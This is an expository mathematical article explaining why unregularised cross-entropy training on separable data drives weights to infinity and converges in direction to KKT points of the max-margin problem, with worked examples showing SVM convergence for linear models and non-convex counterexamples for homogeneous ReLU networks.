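# Why training with unregularised cross-entropy on separable data leads to KKT points of the maximum-margin problem, not always to its global optimum

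## Why cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters that assigns each input to a class. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on a set of labelled examples. Most classifiers, from logistic regression to large neural networks, are trained with cross-entropy as the loss. The basic method for reducing it is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

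If the model is flexible enough to get every training example right, cross-entropy has no minimum. Whatever the parameters are, some larger setting gives a lower loss, so gradient descent keeps pushing them outward unless someone stops training or adds a penalty on large weights. The direction of the parameters can still settle. For a linear classifier, it settles on the solution of the support vector machine, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. For a broad class of neural networks, the limiting direction is only known to satisfy the first-order conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions) of a similar maximum-margin problem, and it may not be the best solution.

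### The losses, and what separable means

Take N training examples, each an input x_n with a label y_n of +1 or −1. A model with parameters θ turns the input into a real number Φ(θ; x_n), whose sign is the predicted class. The product q_n = y_n Φ(θ; x_n) is the signed output on example n. It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The training loss adds up a function ℓ of the signed outputs:

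ℒ(θ) = ℓ(q_1) + … + ℓ(q_N)

The exponential loss is ℓ(q) = exp(−q), and the logistic loss is ℓ(q) = log(1 + exp(−q)), with natural logarithms throughout. The logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes, as Vardi notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). If the model gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−q)), the negative logarithm of that probability is log(1 + exp(−q)). When the model gets an example badly wrong, at q = −5, the exponential loss is 148 and the logistic loss is 5.0. When it gets one comfortably right, at q = 5, the two losses are nearly equal, at 0.00674 and 0.00672.

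With more than two classes, the model produces one score per class, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the exponential of the correct class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend q_n to this case by defining it as the correct class's score minus the highest other score. With K classes, the loss on one example lies between log(1 + exp(−q_n)) and log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−q_n)). So all of these losses shrink like exp(−q) once q is large, and the literature calls them exponential-tailed.

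Training data are separable if some setting of θ makes every q_n positive, so separability depends on both the data and the model. For example, no single threshold on the number line separates −1 and 1 from 0, but the function |x| − ½ does, and two ReLU units (a ReLU outputs max{0, z}) plus a constant can compute it. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) analyses a three-point dataset that a very small ReLU model can fit but a linear classifier cannot. Under conditions on the starting point and the step size η, the training loss after t steps is eventually close to 5/(ηt), so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

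The logistic loss at q = 0 is log 2, about 0.69, so if the loss summed over all examples is below log 2, every example is on the correct side and the data are separable. Lyu and Li assume in their theorems that training reaches such a point. This is a mild assumption for large networks because, as they point out, image classifiers can easily fit even randomly assigned labels.

### The missing minimum

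Let the model be linear, Φ = w·x, and let u be any weight vector that separates the data, so that y_n u·x_n > 0 for every n.

1. ℓ is positive everywhere, so ℒ(w) > 0 at every finite w.
2. Along the ray cu every signed output grows in proportion to c, so ℒ(cu) → 0 as c → ∞. The infimum of the loss is zero, and no w attains it.
3. The slope of the loss in the direction u is u·∇ℒ(w) = Σ ℓ′(q_n) y_n u·x_n. Each term is a negative number times a positive one, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w.

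*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives the first two lines for the logistic loss. The third, which determines how training behaves, comes from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017). Gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss always drives the gradient towards zero. Here the gradient is never exactly zero, so the weights must grow to infinity, and every signed output goes to infinity with them. Soudry and colleagues prove the same for multi-class cross-entropy.

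Statisticians have long known this problem from logistic regression. Minimising the logistic loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Gelman, Hill and Vehtari (2020) warn in *Regression and Other Stories* that the maximum likelihood estimate can be undefined or unreasonable when a fitted model "separates" the data.

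The logistic loss can have a minimum when the data contain contradictory labels. Suppose that the input x = 1 appears three times, twice with label +1 and once with −1. The loss then has its minimum at w = log 2, where the predicted probability of label +1 is two thirds. For non-separable data, *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) notes that the minimiser is finite and unique under a mild condition. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with any fixed λ > 0 makes the minimiser "unique and finite" even on separable data, according to *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025). Everything below concerns training without such a penalty.

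### One training point, worked through

The smallest separable problem has one example, x = 1 with label +1, and one weight w. With the exponential loss, ℒ(w) = exp(−w). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the weight obeys

dw/dt = exp(−w)

Multiplying both sides by exp(w) shows that exp(w) increases at a constant rate of one. Hence

w(t) = log(t + exp(w(0))) and ℒ = 1/(t + exp(w(0)))

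From a start at w(0) = 0 the numbers are as follows.

| Training time t | Weight w | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | about 10⁻³ |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The weight grows without limit, but late in training, doubling the time adds only log 2, about 0.69. On an ordinary plot, the weight would look as if it had converged. The effect of the starting point also fades. At t = one million, the weight in a run that starts at w(0) = 5 is only about 0.00015 larger than in the run in the table.

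Larger datasets behave much the same way. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, considers inputs of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length 1 that gives every example a signed output of at least γ. The loss is now the average of the exponential losses. The length of its gradient then lies between γℒ and ℒ, and gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the square of that length. Integrating gives

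1/(1/ℒ(0) + t) ≤ ℒ(t) ≤ 1/(1/ℒ(0) + γ²t)

and a weight norm of at least log(1/ℒ(0) + γ²t). With ℒ(0) = 1 and γ = 0.1, the loss at t = one million is somewhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and the norm is at least 9.2. The one-point problem has γ = 1, so there the two bounds on the loss coincide.

### Direction and margin

Multiplying w by 10 multiplies every output w·x by 10 without changing its sign, so the predictions stay the same but the model's confidence changes. A signed output of 1 gives the correct label a probability of 73%, while a signed output of 10 gives it 99.995%. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts this with regression, where some finite weight vectors have zero error and one can ask which of them training selects. In separable classification, no finite weight vector reaches zero loss, so it is natural to ask about the direction w/‖w‖ instead.

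Training converges in direction if θ/‖θ‖ approaches a limit while ‖θ‖ goes to infinity. Soudry and colleagues' version of the one-point problem has two weights and the input (1, 0). The first weight grows as in the table, and the second stays at its initial value because its input is zero, which makes its gradient zero. If the first weight starts at 0 and the second at 1, the weight vector points about 4 degrees away from (1, 0) at t = one million. This angle tends to zero as the first weight grows, although the second weight remains 1.

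For neural networks, the claim that only direction matters needs an assumption. A model is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c to the power L:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x)

A linear classifier has L = 1. A plain ReLU network without bias terms has L equal to its number of layers, because each layer contributes a factor of c when all the weights are multiplied by c. For example, doubling all the weights of a two-layer network quadruples its output. According to Vardi, a ReLU network is still homogeneous if it has biases in the first hidden layer, but generally not if it has biases in later layers or skip connections.

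Line 3 of the argument above holds only in part for these models. A ReLU network of two or more layers has zero gradient when all its weights are zero, so it does have a stationary point, where the logistic loss is N log 2. But no parameters that classify the training data correctly form a stationary point, because scaling them up raises every signed output and lowers the loss.

Many directions may separate the same data, and the loss tends to zero along each of them. The margin is the usual way to rank them. For parameters θ the margin is the smallest signed output over the training set, and the normalised margin divides out the scale:

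normalised margin = min q_n(θ) / ‖θ‖^L

In a linear classifier, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example when all the examples are classified correctly.

The points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), both labelled +1 and taken from a demonstration by Soudry and colleagues, illustrate the ranking. The direction (1, 0) separates them with signed outputs of 0.5 and 1.5, so its normalised margin is 0.5. The direction (1, 1)/√2 gives √2, about 1.41, on both points, which is the largest margin any direction achieves. The exponential loss tends to zero in both directions as the weight vector grows, but at any large finite length it is much smaller in the second. With a weight vector of length 10, the loss is about 0.0067 in the first direction and 0.0000014 in the second. The example with the smallest signed output contributes the largest term, which dominates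 the sum. This is the basic reason margins matter when studying this loss, even though its definition doesn't include them.

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) finds the linear classifier with the largest margin by solving

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_n w·x_n ≥ 1 for every n

For the two points above, the solution is w = (½, ½). This form has no intercept. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds one, but the intercept then counts towards the norm, unlike in the textbook SVM.

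The same problem makes sense for any homogeneous model: minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every n. This is the max-margin problem. Lyu and Li show in a few steps why minimising a norm amounts to maximising a margin. Fix a direction in which all signed outputs are positive, and write γ̄ for its normalised margin. Parameters of length r in that direction have a smallest signed output of γ̄ r^L. They meet the constraints exactly when r is at least γ̄^(−1/L), so the smallest objective available in that direction is ½γ̄^(−2/L). This falls as γ̄ rises, and the best direction is therefore the one with the largest normalised margin. (For the two points, γ̄ = √2 and L = 1 give ¼, which is indeed ½‖(½, ½)‖².)

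A network's normalised margin depends on its parameters, not only on the function they compute. Take the two-layer model Φ = vwx and the single example x = 1 with label +1. The settings (v, w) = (1, 4) and (2, 2) both compute 4x, but their normalised margins are 4/17 and 4/8. Vardi therefore distinguishes margin maximisation in parameter space from margin maximisation in predictor space. The general theorems about homogeneous networks concern parameter space.

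Implicit bias is a training algorithm's preference for some perfect-fit solutions over others when no penalty in the loss favours them. The hope behind much of this research is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards large margins, since learning theory connects large margins with good performance on new data.

### Two readings of "not a global minimum"

The global optimum that training can miss is that of the maximum-margin problem. Training on separable data usually does drive the loss towards its global infimum, zero. For a homogeneous network under gradient flow, this happens once the network has classified every example correctly with a low enough loss. Soudry and colleagues write that gradient descent on a linear classifier "converges to the global minimum", by which they mean zero loss, although no finite weights achieve it.

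The limiting direction may not have the globally largest margin. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives examples of two-layer ReLU networks for which gradient flow drives the loss to zero but converges to a direction that is not even a local optimum of the max-margin problem. Arbitrarily small changes to that direction can increase the network's normalised margin.

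For linear classifiers, as the loss approaches its infimum, the direction approaches the global solution of the SVM problem. This is because the problem is convex. Each constraint y_n w·x_n ≥ 1 defines a half-space, so the feasible set is an intersection of half-spaces, and on such a set the first-order conditions guarantee a global optimum. One hidden layer is enough to make the feasible set non-convex. In the model Φ = vwx, the constraint for the single example is vw ≥ 1, which (1, 1) and (−1, −1) satisfy but their midpoint (0, 0) does not. So the loss can vanish without the margin approaching its global maximum only in models whose constraints are non-convex. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) treats two optimisers popular for large networks and measures margins in norms other than the Euclidean one, but it also states its results in terms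 of KKT conditions rather than global optimality, because the max-margin problem for general homogeneous models is non-convex.

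## KKT points, local optima and global optima

A point θ is feasible for the max-margin problem if every signed output is at least 1. Under the usual definitions of an optimum (Cartis, *Constrained optimization problems and their optimality conditions*), a feasible θ is a global optimum if no feasible point has a smaller norm, and a local optimum if no feasible point within some small distance of θ has a smaller norm.

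Checking either definition directly requires comparing θ with infinitely many other points, whereas the KKT conditions use only the signed outputs and their gradients at θ. As Vardi notes, they extend the method of Lagrange multipliers from equality constraints to inequalities. William Karush stated them in a master's thesis in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published them in 1951.

### The conditions, and forces in balance

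A point θ is a KKT point of the max-margin problem if there are numbers λ_1, …, λ_N, called multipliers, such that

1. q_n(θ) ≥ 1 for every n,
2. θ = λ_1 ∇q_1(θ) + … + λ_N ∇q_N(θ), with every λ_n ≥ 0,
3. λ_n = 0 whenever q_n(θ) > 1.

The left side of condition 2 is θ because θ is the gradient of ½‖θ‖². For margins in other norms, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* replaces it with a generalised gradient of ½‖θ‖², where ‖·‖ is that norm.

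*First Order Optimality Conditions for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Hauser, 2005) explains the conditions with a ball on a surface. The height of the surface is the objective, and vertical walls keep the ball inside the feasible region. Here the surface is a bowl with its lowest point at the origin, which is infeasible because a homogeneous model outputs zero there. The slope pulls the ball towards the origin with a force of −θ. The wall for training example n pushes in the direction ∇q_n(θ), in which the signed output q_n rises fastest, and λ_n is the strength of the push. Walls can only push, so λ_n is never negative, and a wall that the ball does not touch exerts no force. The ball stays at rest if the forces cancel, which is condition 2.

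Take the two training points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) again. At the SVM solution w = (½, ½) both signed outputs are exactly 1, and multipliers of ¼ balance the forces:

¼ (0.5, 1.5) + ¼ (1.5, 0.5) = (½, ½)

At (½, ½), a third example at (2, 2) would have a signed output of 2, so its multiplier would be zero. The vector (2, 0) is also feasible, with signed outputs of 1 and 3 on the first two examples, but it is not a KKT point. Only the first constraint holds with equality there, and (2, 0) is not a multiple of (0.5, 1.5). Moving along the boundary of that constraint towards (½, ½), where the second constraint also holds with equality, reduces the norm.

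A ReLU network may have no gradient at a kink, where the input to some neuron is exactly zero. The definition then uses the Clarke subdifferential, which contains every limit of gradients at differentiable points approaching the kink, and every weighted average of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1. Condition 2 requires only that the stationarity equation hold for some choice of vectors from these sets. Lyu and Li use this version, as does *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (2025).

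### Why a KKT point of the SVM is the global optimum

In a linear model, q_n(w) = y_n w·x_n, so the gradient ∇q_n is y_n x_n at every w. Let w be a KKT point and u any feasible vector.

1. The inner product of condition 2 with u is w·u = Σ λ_n y_n x_n·u.
2. Since u is feasible, each y_n x_n·u is at least 1. No multiplier is negative, so w·u ≥ Σ λ_n.
3. For u = w, condition 3 makes the signed output exactly 1 wherever λ_n > 0. Hence ‖w‖² = Σ λ_n.
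4. Together these give w·u ≥ ‖w‖². An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so ‖u‖‖w‖ ≥ ‖w‖² and ‖u‖ ≥ ‖w‖.

No feasible vector is shorter than w, and equality in step 4 holds only if u = w, so the SVM has exactly one KKT point. In the example above, the multipliers add up to ½, which equals ‖(½, ½)‖².

Step 2 relies on linearity. In a linear model, y_n x_n·u is both the gradient at w multiplied by u and the signed output at u. In a nonlinear model these two numbers generally differ, and the feasibility of u bounds only the signed output.

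The argument also works with convexity in place of linearity. *The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions*, a set of lecture notes, has a proof for convex problems in general, and the same idea applies here. If the feasible set is convex, the straight line from a KKT point θ to any other feasible point u stays inside it. A signed output that equals 1 at θ therefore cannot initially decrease along that line, so ∇q_n(θ)·(u − θ) ≥ 0. Multiplying by λ_n and summing over n gives θ·(u − θ) ≥ 0, the same inequality as in step 4. In *Optimality conditions for constrained optimization*, Davenport and Romberg explain geometrically that the direction from an optimum to any other feasible point makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction of steepest descent. Diehl, in *Nonlinear Optimization*, quotes R. T. Rockafellar's 1993 remark that the "great watershed in optimization" is between convex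 and non-convex problems, rather than linear and nonlinear ones.

### Two problems where the conditions are not enough

Two small problems show what can go wrong without convexity. In both, the parameters are x and y and the objective is ½(x² + y²).

**Problem (a): x + y² ≥ 1.** The gradient of the constraint function is (1, 2y). At (1, 0) this is (1, 0), so λ = 1 balances the forces and (1, 0) is a KKT point with objective value 0.5. It is not a local optimum. On the wall x = 1 − y², the objective is

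½(1 − y² + y⁴)

which falls as soon as y moves away from zero in either direction. At (0.99, 0.1), for example, it is about 0.495. The minimum is at y² = ½ and x = ½, with a value of 0.375. The two points there, one with positive y and one with negative y, are KKT points with λ = ½, and both are global optima.

The KKT conditions at (1, 0) depend only on the linear approximation of the constraint there, x ≥ 1, and (1, 0) is the shortest vector that satisfies x ≥ 1. But the constraint's actual boundary curves more sharply than the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so it passes inside the circle on both sides of (1, 0). In the ball picture, (1, 0) is an unstable equilibrium. Step 2 of the SVM proof fails here because u = (½, 0.71) is feasible, but its dot product with the gradient at (1, 0) is only ½.

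**Problem (b)** has the constraint max(x, 2y) ≥ 1. The function max(x, 2y) is homogeneous of degree 1 and contains a ReLU, since it equals x + max{0, 2y − x}. The feasible set is the union of two half-planes, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ ½. Near (1, 0), the feasible set is just the half-plane x ≥ 1, whose shortest vector is (1, 0), so this point is a local optimum. The global optimum is (0, ½), in the other half-plane. Any continuous feasible path from (1, 0) to (0, ½) must increase the norm along the way.

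The problem has a third KKT point at the kink.

| KKT point | Multiplier | ½(x² + y²) | Normalised margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ½) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 | global optimum |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | local optimum only |
| (1, ½) | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.89 | not a local optimum |

The boundaries of the two half-planes meet at (1, ½), where the Clarke subdifferential contains every weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 2). One of these is (0.8, 0.4), and 1.25 times that vector is (1, ½), so the point satisfies the KKT stationarity condition. Yet moving straight down along the line x = 1 keeps the point feasible and immediately reduces its norm. The direction of (1, ½) has a smaller normalised margin than all nearby directions. A KKT point of a model with kinks can therefore be a local minimum of the margin that the problem is meant to maximise.

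In a textbook problem, one can find the global optimum by listing every KKT point and comparing their objective values. Hauser does this for a two-variable problem and finds four KKT points, with values from −0.7071 to 1.0845. The lowest must be the global minimum. A training run approaches one KKT point without finding the others. Vardi and colleagues compare proving that training reaches a KKT point to proving that an unconstrained optimisation method reaches a point of zero gradient, which may not be a minimum.

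### Why every optimum is still a KKT point

In other kinds of problem, an optimum can also fail to be a KKT point. Suppose the objective is still ½(x² + y²) but the constraint is (x − 1)³ ≥ 0. This constraint is equivalent to x ≥ 1, so the optimum is (1, 0). But the gradient of (x − 1)³ is zero there, so no multiple of it can balance the objective's gradient, which is (1, 0). Hauser describes another failure, in which two constraint boundaries touch tangentially at the optimum and the constraint gradients cannot balance the objective's gradient.

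A constraint qualification is a condition that rules out such cases. Hauser's lecture assumes that the gradients of all tight constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent. That is a lot to ask of training data, since two identical support vectors already violate it. Lyu and Li instead use the weaker Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition, which requires a single direction v that raises every tight constraint at a positive rate:

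∇q_n(θ)·v > 0 for every n with q_n(θ) = 1

For a homogeneous model, v = θ always works. Scaling the parameters up raises every positive signed output, and the rate follows from differentiating q_n(cθ) = c^L q_n(θ) with respect to c at c = 1:

∇q_n(θ)·θ = L q_n(θ)

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. At a tight constraint the right side equals L, which is positive. Lyu and Li prove that the identity also holds for every vector in the Clarke subdifferential, so ReLU networks satisfy the condition too.

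Suppose that θ is a local optimum for a smooth homogeneous model, but no non-negative multipliers λ_n satisfy θ = Σ λ_n ∇q_n(θ), where the sum runs over the tight constraints. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, then provides a direction d with θ·d < 0 and ∇q_n(θ)·d ≥ 0 for every tight constraint. A small step along d shortens θ, but it may break a constraint whose signed output is flat to first order and then curves downwards. Moving along d + εθ avoids this problem, because every tight signed output then rises at a rate of at least εL. If ε > 0 is small enough, the norm also falls, so a short step reaches a feasible point with a smaller norm, which contradicts local optimality. *The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* uses the same method for convex problems, adding a small step towards a point that satisfies every constraint strictly.

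For homogeneous models, every global optimum is a local optimum and every local optimum is a KKT point. Problem (b) is a counterexample to both converses.

Euler's theorem has another use. Taking the inner product of condition 2 with θ gives

‖θ‖² = L (λ_1 + … + λ_N)

so at least one multiplier is positive at every KKT point, and at least one training example has a signed output of exactly 1. The individual multipliers may not be unique. If the training set contains two copies of a support vector, for instance, the copies can share their combined multiplier in any proportion.

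### What second derivatives add

The difference between the KKT points of problem (a) is one of curvature, which first derivatives do not measure. Hauser (2005), in *Second Order Optimality Conditions for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, gives the standard test for smooth problems. For the max-margin problem it uses the matrix

H = I − Σ λ_n ∇²q_n(θ)

where the identity matrix I is the curvature of the bowl and ∇²q_n is the matrix of second derivatives of q_n. The directions d to examine are those that leave the signed outputs with positive multipliers unchanged to first order and do not lower any other tight one. Along all other feasible directions the norm already rises to first order. If the tight gradients are linearly independent, a local optimum must have d·Hd ≥ 0 for every such d. Conversely, a KKT point with d·Hd > 0 for every such d is a strict local optimum, which means that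 every other feasible point nearby has a larger norm.

In problem (a), the multiplier at (1, 0) is 1, and the second derivative of x + y² in the y direction is 2. The direction d = (0, 1) runs along the constraint boundary and gives d·Hd = 1 − 2 = −1, so this point fails the test. At (½, 0.71), the multiplier is ½, and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0. The direction along the boundary is (√2, −1), which gives d·Hd = 2, so this point passes. In a linear model, ∇²q_n is zero and H = I, so every KKT point passes.

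The test is local. In problem (b), the constraint function equals x near (1, 0) and H is the identity matrix, so the point passes even though its objective value is four times the global minimum. The test does not apply at the kink (1, ½) because the second derivatives do not exist there.

Even without kinks, the strict version is hard to use for networks. Vardi and colleagues point out that it was not known when such conditions hold, even for linear networks, which have no activation function. Symmetry is one obstacle. In a fully connected linear network with two or more hidden neurons, rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the outputs nor the norm. Each optimum therefore belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones, so it is not strict and the sufficient condition cannot hold.

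## Linear classifiers: gradient descent finds the support vector machine

The SVM problem has exactly one KKT point, and it is the global optimum. So to prove that gradient descent on a linear classifier finds the SVM solution, it is enough to show that the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions. Soudry and colleagues show this and also work out how fast the direction converges.

### The theorem

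Their main theorem needs four assumptions:

1. A linear classifier without an intercept can separate the data.
2. The loss is positive and falls strictly to zero as the signed output grows. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β, and does not vanish for very wrong predictions.
3. For large q, the slope −ℓ′(q) equals exp(−q) up to a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially. The logistic and exponential losses both satisfy this.
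4. The step size η is fixed and smaller than 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs.

The exponential loss has no global β, but a step size below 1/ℒ(w(0)) works for it. Under these assumptions, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin SVM solution. For almost all datasets the residual ρ(t) stays bounded, and for the rest it grows at most like log log t. In either case log t outgrows it, so w/‖w‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The starting point and the step size affect only the residual.

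### Why the limit satisfies the KKT conditions

From here on, x_n stands for the input already multiplied by its label, so that q_n = w·x_n. With the exponential loss, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

−∇ℒ(w) = exp(−w·x_1) x_1 + … + exp(−w·x_N) x_N

The outline of the argument is as follows.

1. The weights go to infinity, and so does every signed output.
2. Suppose that w/‖w‖ approaches some limit. Examples with larger margins in that direction then drop out of the gradient. If two examples have signed outputs of 10 and 15, the first has 148 times the coefficient of the second. Once the weights have doubled, the outputs are 20 and 30 and the ratio is about 22,000.
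3. What remains of the gradient is a combination of the examples with the smallest margin, which are the support vectors. Its coefficients are exponentials, so they cannot be negative.
4. The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps so far. Since they grow without limit, the late steps determine their direction, which must therefore also be a non-negative combination of support vectors.

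If we rescale the limit so that its smallest signed output is 1, it satisfies the three KKT conditions for the SVM: every constraint holds, the vector is a non-negative combination of the x_n, and only examples with a signed output of exactly 1 have positive coefficients.

This outline assumes that a limit exists. The full proof avoids the assumption by starting from the expected answer and bounding the error. For gradient flow with the exponential loss it takes only a few lines. Let λ_n be the SVM's multipliers, and choose a fixed vector w̃ with exp(−w̃·x_n) = λ_n for every support vector. Define the error as

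r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃

Since ŵ·x_n = 1 for a support vector, its coefficient in the gradient is (λ_n/t) exp(−x_n·r). The term ŵ log t grows at the rate ŵ/t, and ŵ = Σ λ_n x_n. Writing z_n for x_n·r, the support vectors therefore change ½‖r‖² at the rate

(1/t) Σ λ_n (exp(−z_n) − 1) z_n

No term in this sum is positive, because exp(−z) − 1 and z have opposite signs when z ≠ 0. The other examples have signed outputs of at least some κ > 1 at ŵ, so they can increase ½‖r‖² at a rate of at most a constant times t^(−κ). The integral of t^(−κ) from any positive time to infinity is finite, so r stays bounded. The proof for finite steps and other losses is similar but has more error terms to bound.

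The vector w̃ exists only if every support vector has a positive multiplier. Soudry and colleagues prove that this condition fails only on a set of datasets of measure zero, so it holds with probability one when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) is an exception. Here ŵ = (1, 0), and both examples have a signed output of 1, but the second has a multiplier of zero. Under gradient flow from the origin, the two weights satisfy exp(w_2) + w_2 = w_1 + 1. The first weight grows like log t, so the second grows like log log t. The weight vector still turns towards (1, 0), but slowly. It is about 10 degrees away at t = 10⁶ and 8 degrees away at t = 10⁹.

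### A check by hand

The demonstration by Soudry and colleagues has four support vectors, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) with label +1 and their negatives with label −1, plus twelve other points further from the boundary. Multiplying each support vector by its label gives two copies each of (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The solution is still ŵ = (½, ½), with a total multiplier of ¼ on each distinct point and a margin of √2.

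Gradient flow on these four points has an exact solution. If training starts from the origin, the two weights remain equal by symmetry. Call their common value a. Every signed output is 2a, so da/dt = 4 exp(−2a), and hence

w(t) = (½, ½) log(1 + 8t)

For large t this is ŵ log t plus a residual w̃ = (½, ½) log 8, so exp(−w̃·x_n) equals 1/8 for each of the four points. Each distinct point appears twice, so its two terms sum to ¼, as the KKT conditions require.

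### How slow the convergence is

In that example the direction is right from the start because of the symmetry. Suppose instead that the training set contains 100 copies of (0.5, 1.5) and one copy of (1.5, 0.5). Repeating a constraint does not change the SVM solution, but early in training the 100 copies dominate the gradient and pull the weights towards (0.5, 1.5). Solving the gradient flow equations from the origin gives the following values.

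| Time t | Training loss | Weight norm | Angle to SVM direction | Normalised margin | Gap to √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.8 | 14.4° | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 22.4 | 8.4° | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | 41.8 | 4.5° | 1.35 | 0.059 |

Each row squares the time of the row before, and the gap roughly halves. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The distance between w/‖w‖ and its limit also shrinks like 1/log t for almost all datasets, and like log log t/log t at worst. The one-point problem with two weights shows that, apart from the log log t factor, these rates cannot be improved for gradient descent with a fixed step size.

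The margin in the first row is still 16% below its maximum, even though a training loss of one two-millionth would normally count as converged. The theorem describes the limit of training, and a classifier trained in practice may be some way from that limit. Bao and others study the early stages of training for this reason.

Part of the slowness comes from the fixed step size, since the gradient shrinks like 1/t. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, divide the step size by the length of the gradient. For the exponential loss, they prove that the margin gap then shrinks like log t/√t. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) cites later analyses that improve this to 1/t for normalised gradient descent and log t/t² for accelerated methods. All of these methods approach the same SVM solution. So do stochastic gradient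 descent and gradient descent with momentum, according to the review of earlier proofs in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), whereas Adam can approach a maximum margin in a different norm.

### Rising validation loss, falling validation error

On separable data, the loss on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) can rise while the classifier makes fewer errors on that set. This can mislead practitioners, who often stop training when the validation loss starts to rise. The SVM solution classifies all the training examples correctly, but it usually gets some validation examples wrong. The logistic loss on a badly misclassified example is approximately the magnitude of its negative signed output, and this magnitude grows in proportion to log t. If ŵ gives a validation example a signed output of −0.5, its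 loss is about 6.9 at t = 10⁶ and 13.8 at t = 10¹². If the classifier gets ten such examples wrong at the earlier time and nine at the later one, the total loss on these errors rises from 69 to 124.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows at least like log t if the SVM solution misclassifies even one validation example. They illustrate the effect with a convolutional network trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network is not a linear classifier, so the theorem does not apply to it, and by current standards it is a small experiment. These are some of the values they report:

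| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls by more than a quarter. This is good evidence that the two can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that training beyond a perfect fit helps, because most of the improvement came while the network still misclassified some training examples. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, when the training error was zero, the validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

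Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error to decide when to stop, and argue that a rising validation loss does not mean the model is getting worse. This is right if only the predicted class matters. If someone uses the predicted probabilities, the rising loss is a problem, because the model is assigning higher probabilities to its wrong predictions.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector w_k per class and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·x. In this setting x_n is the original input and y_n its class. For almost all separable datasets and a small enough step size, Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent on cross-entropy gives w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual, where the ŵ_k solve the K-class SVM:

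minimise ‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖² subject to w_(y_n)·x_n ≥ w_k·x_n + 1 for every n and every wrong class k

The proof is similar to the two-class one, but with one constraint for each example and each wrong class. These constraints are linear in the weights, so the problem is still convex and its KKT point is still the global optimum. For K = 2, the solution is ŵ_1 = ŵ/2 and ŵ_2 = −ŵ/2, which is the same classifier as before.

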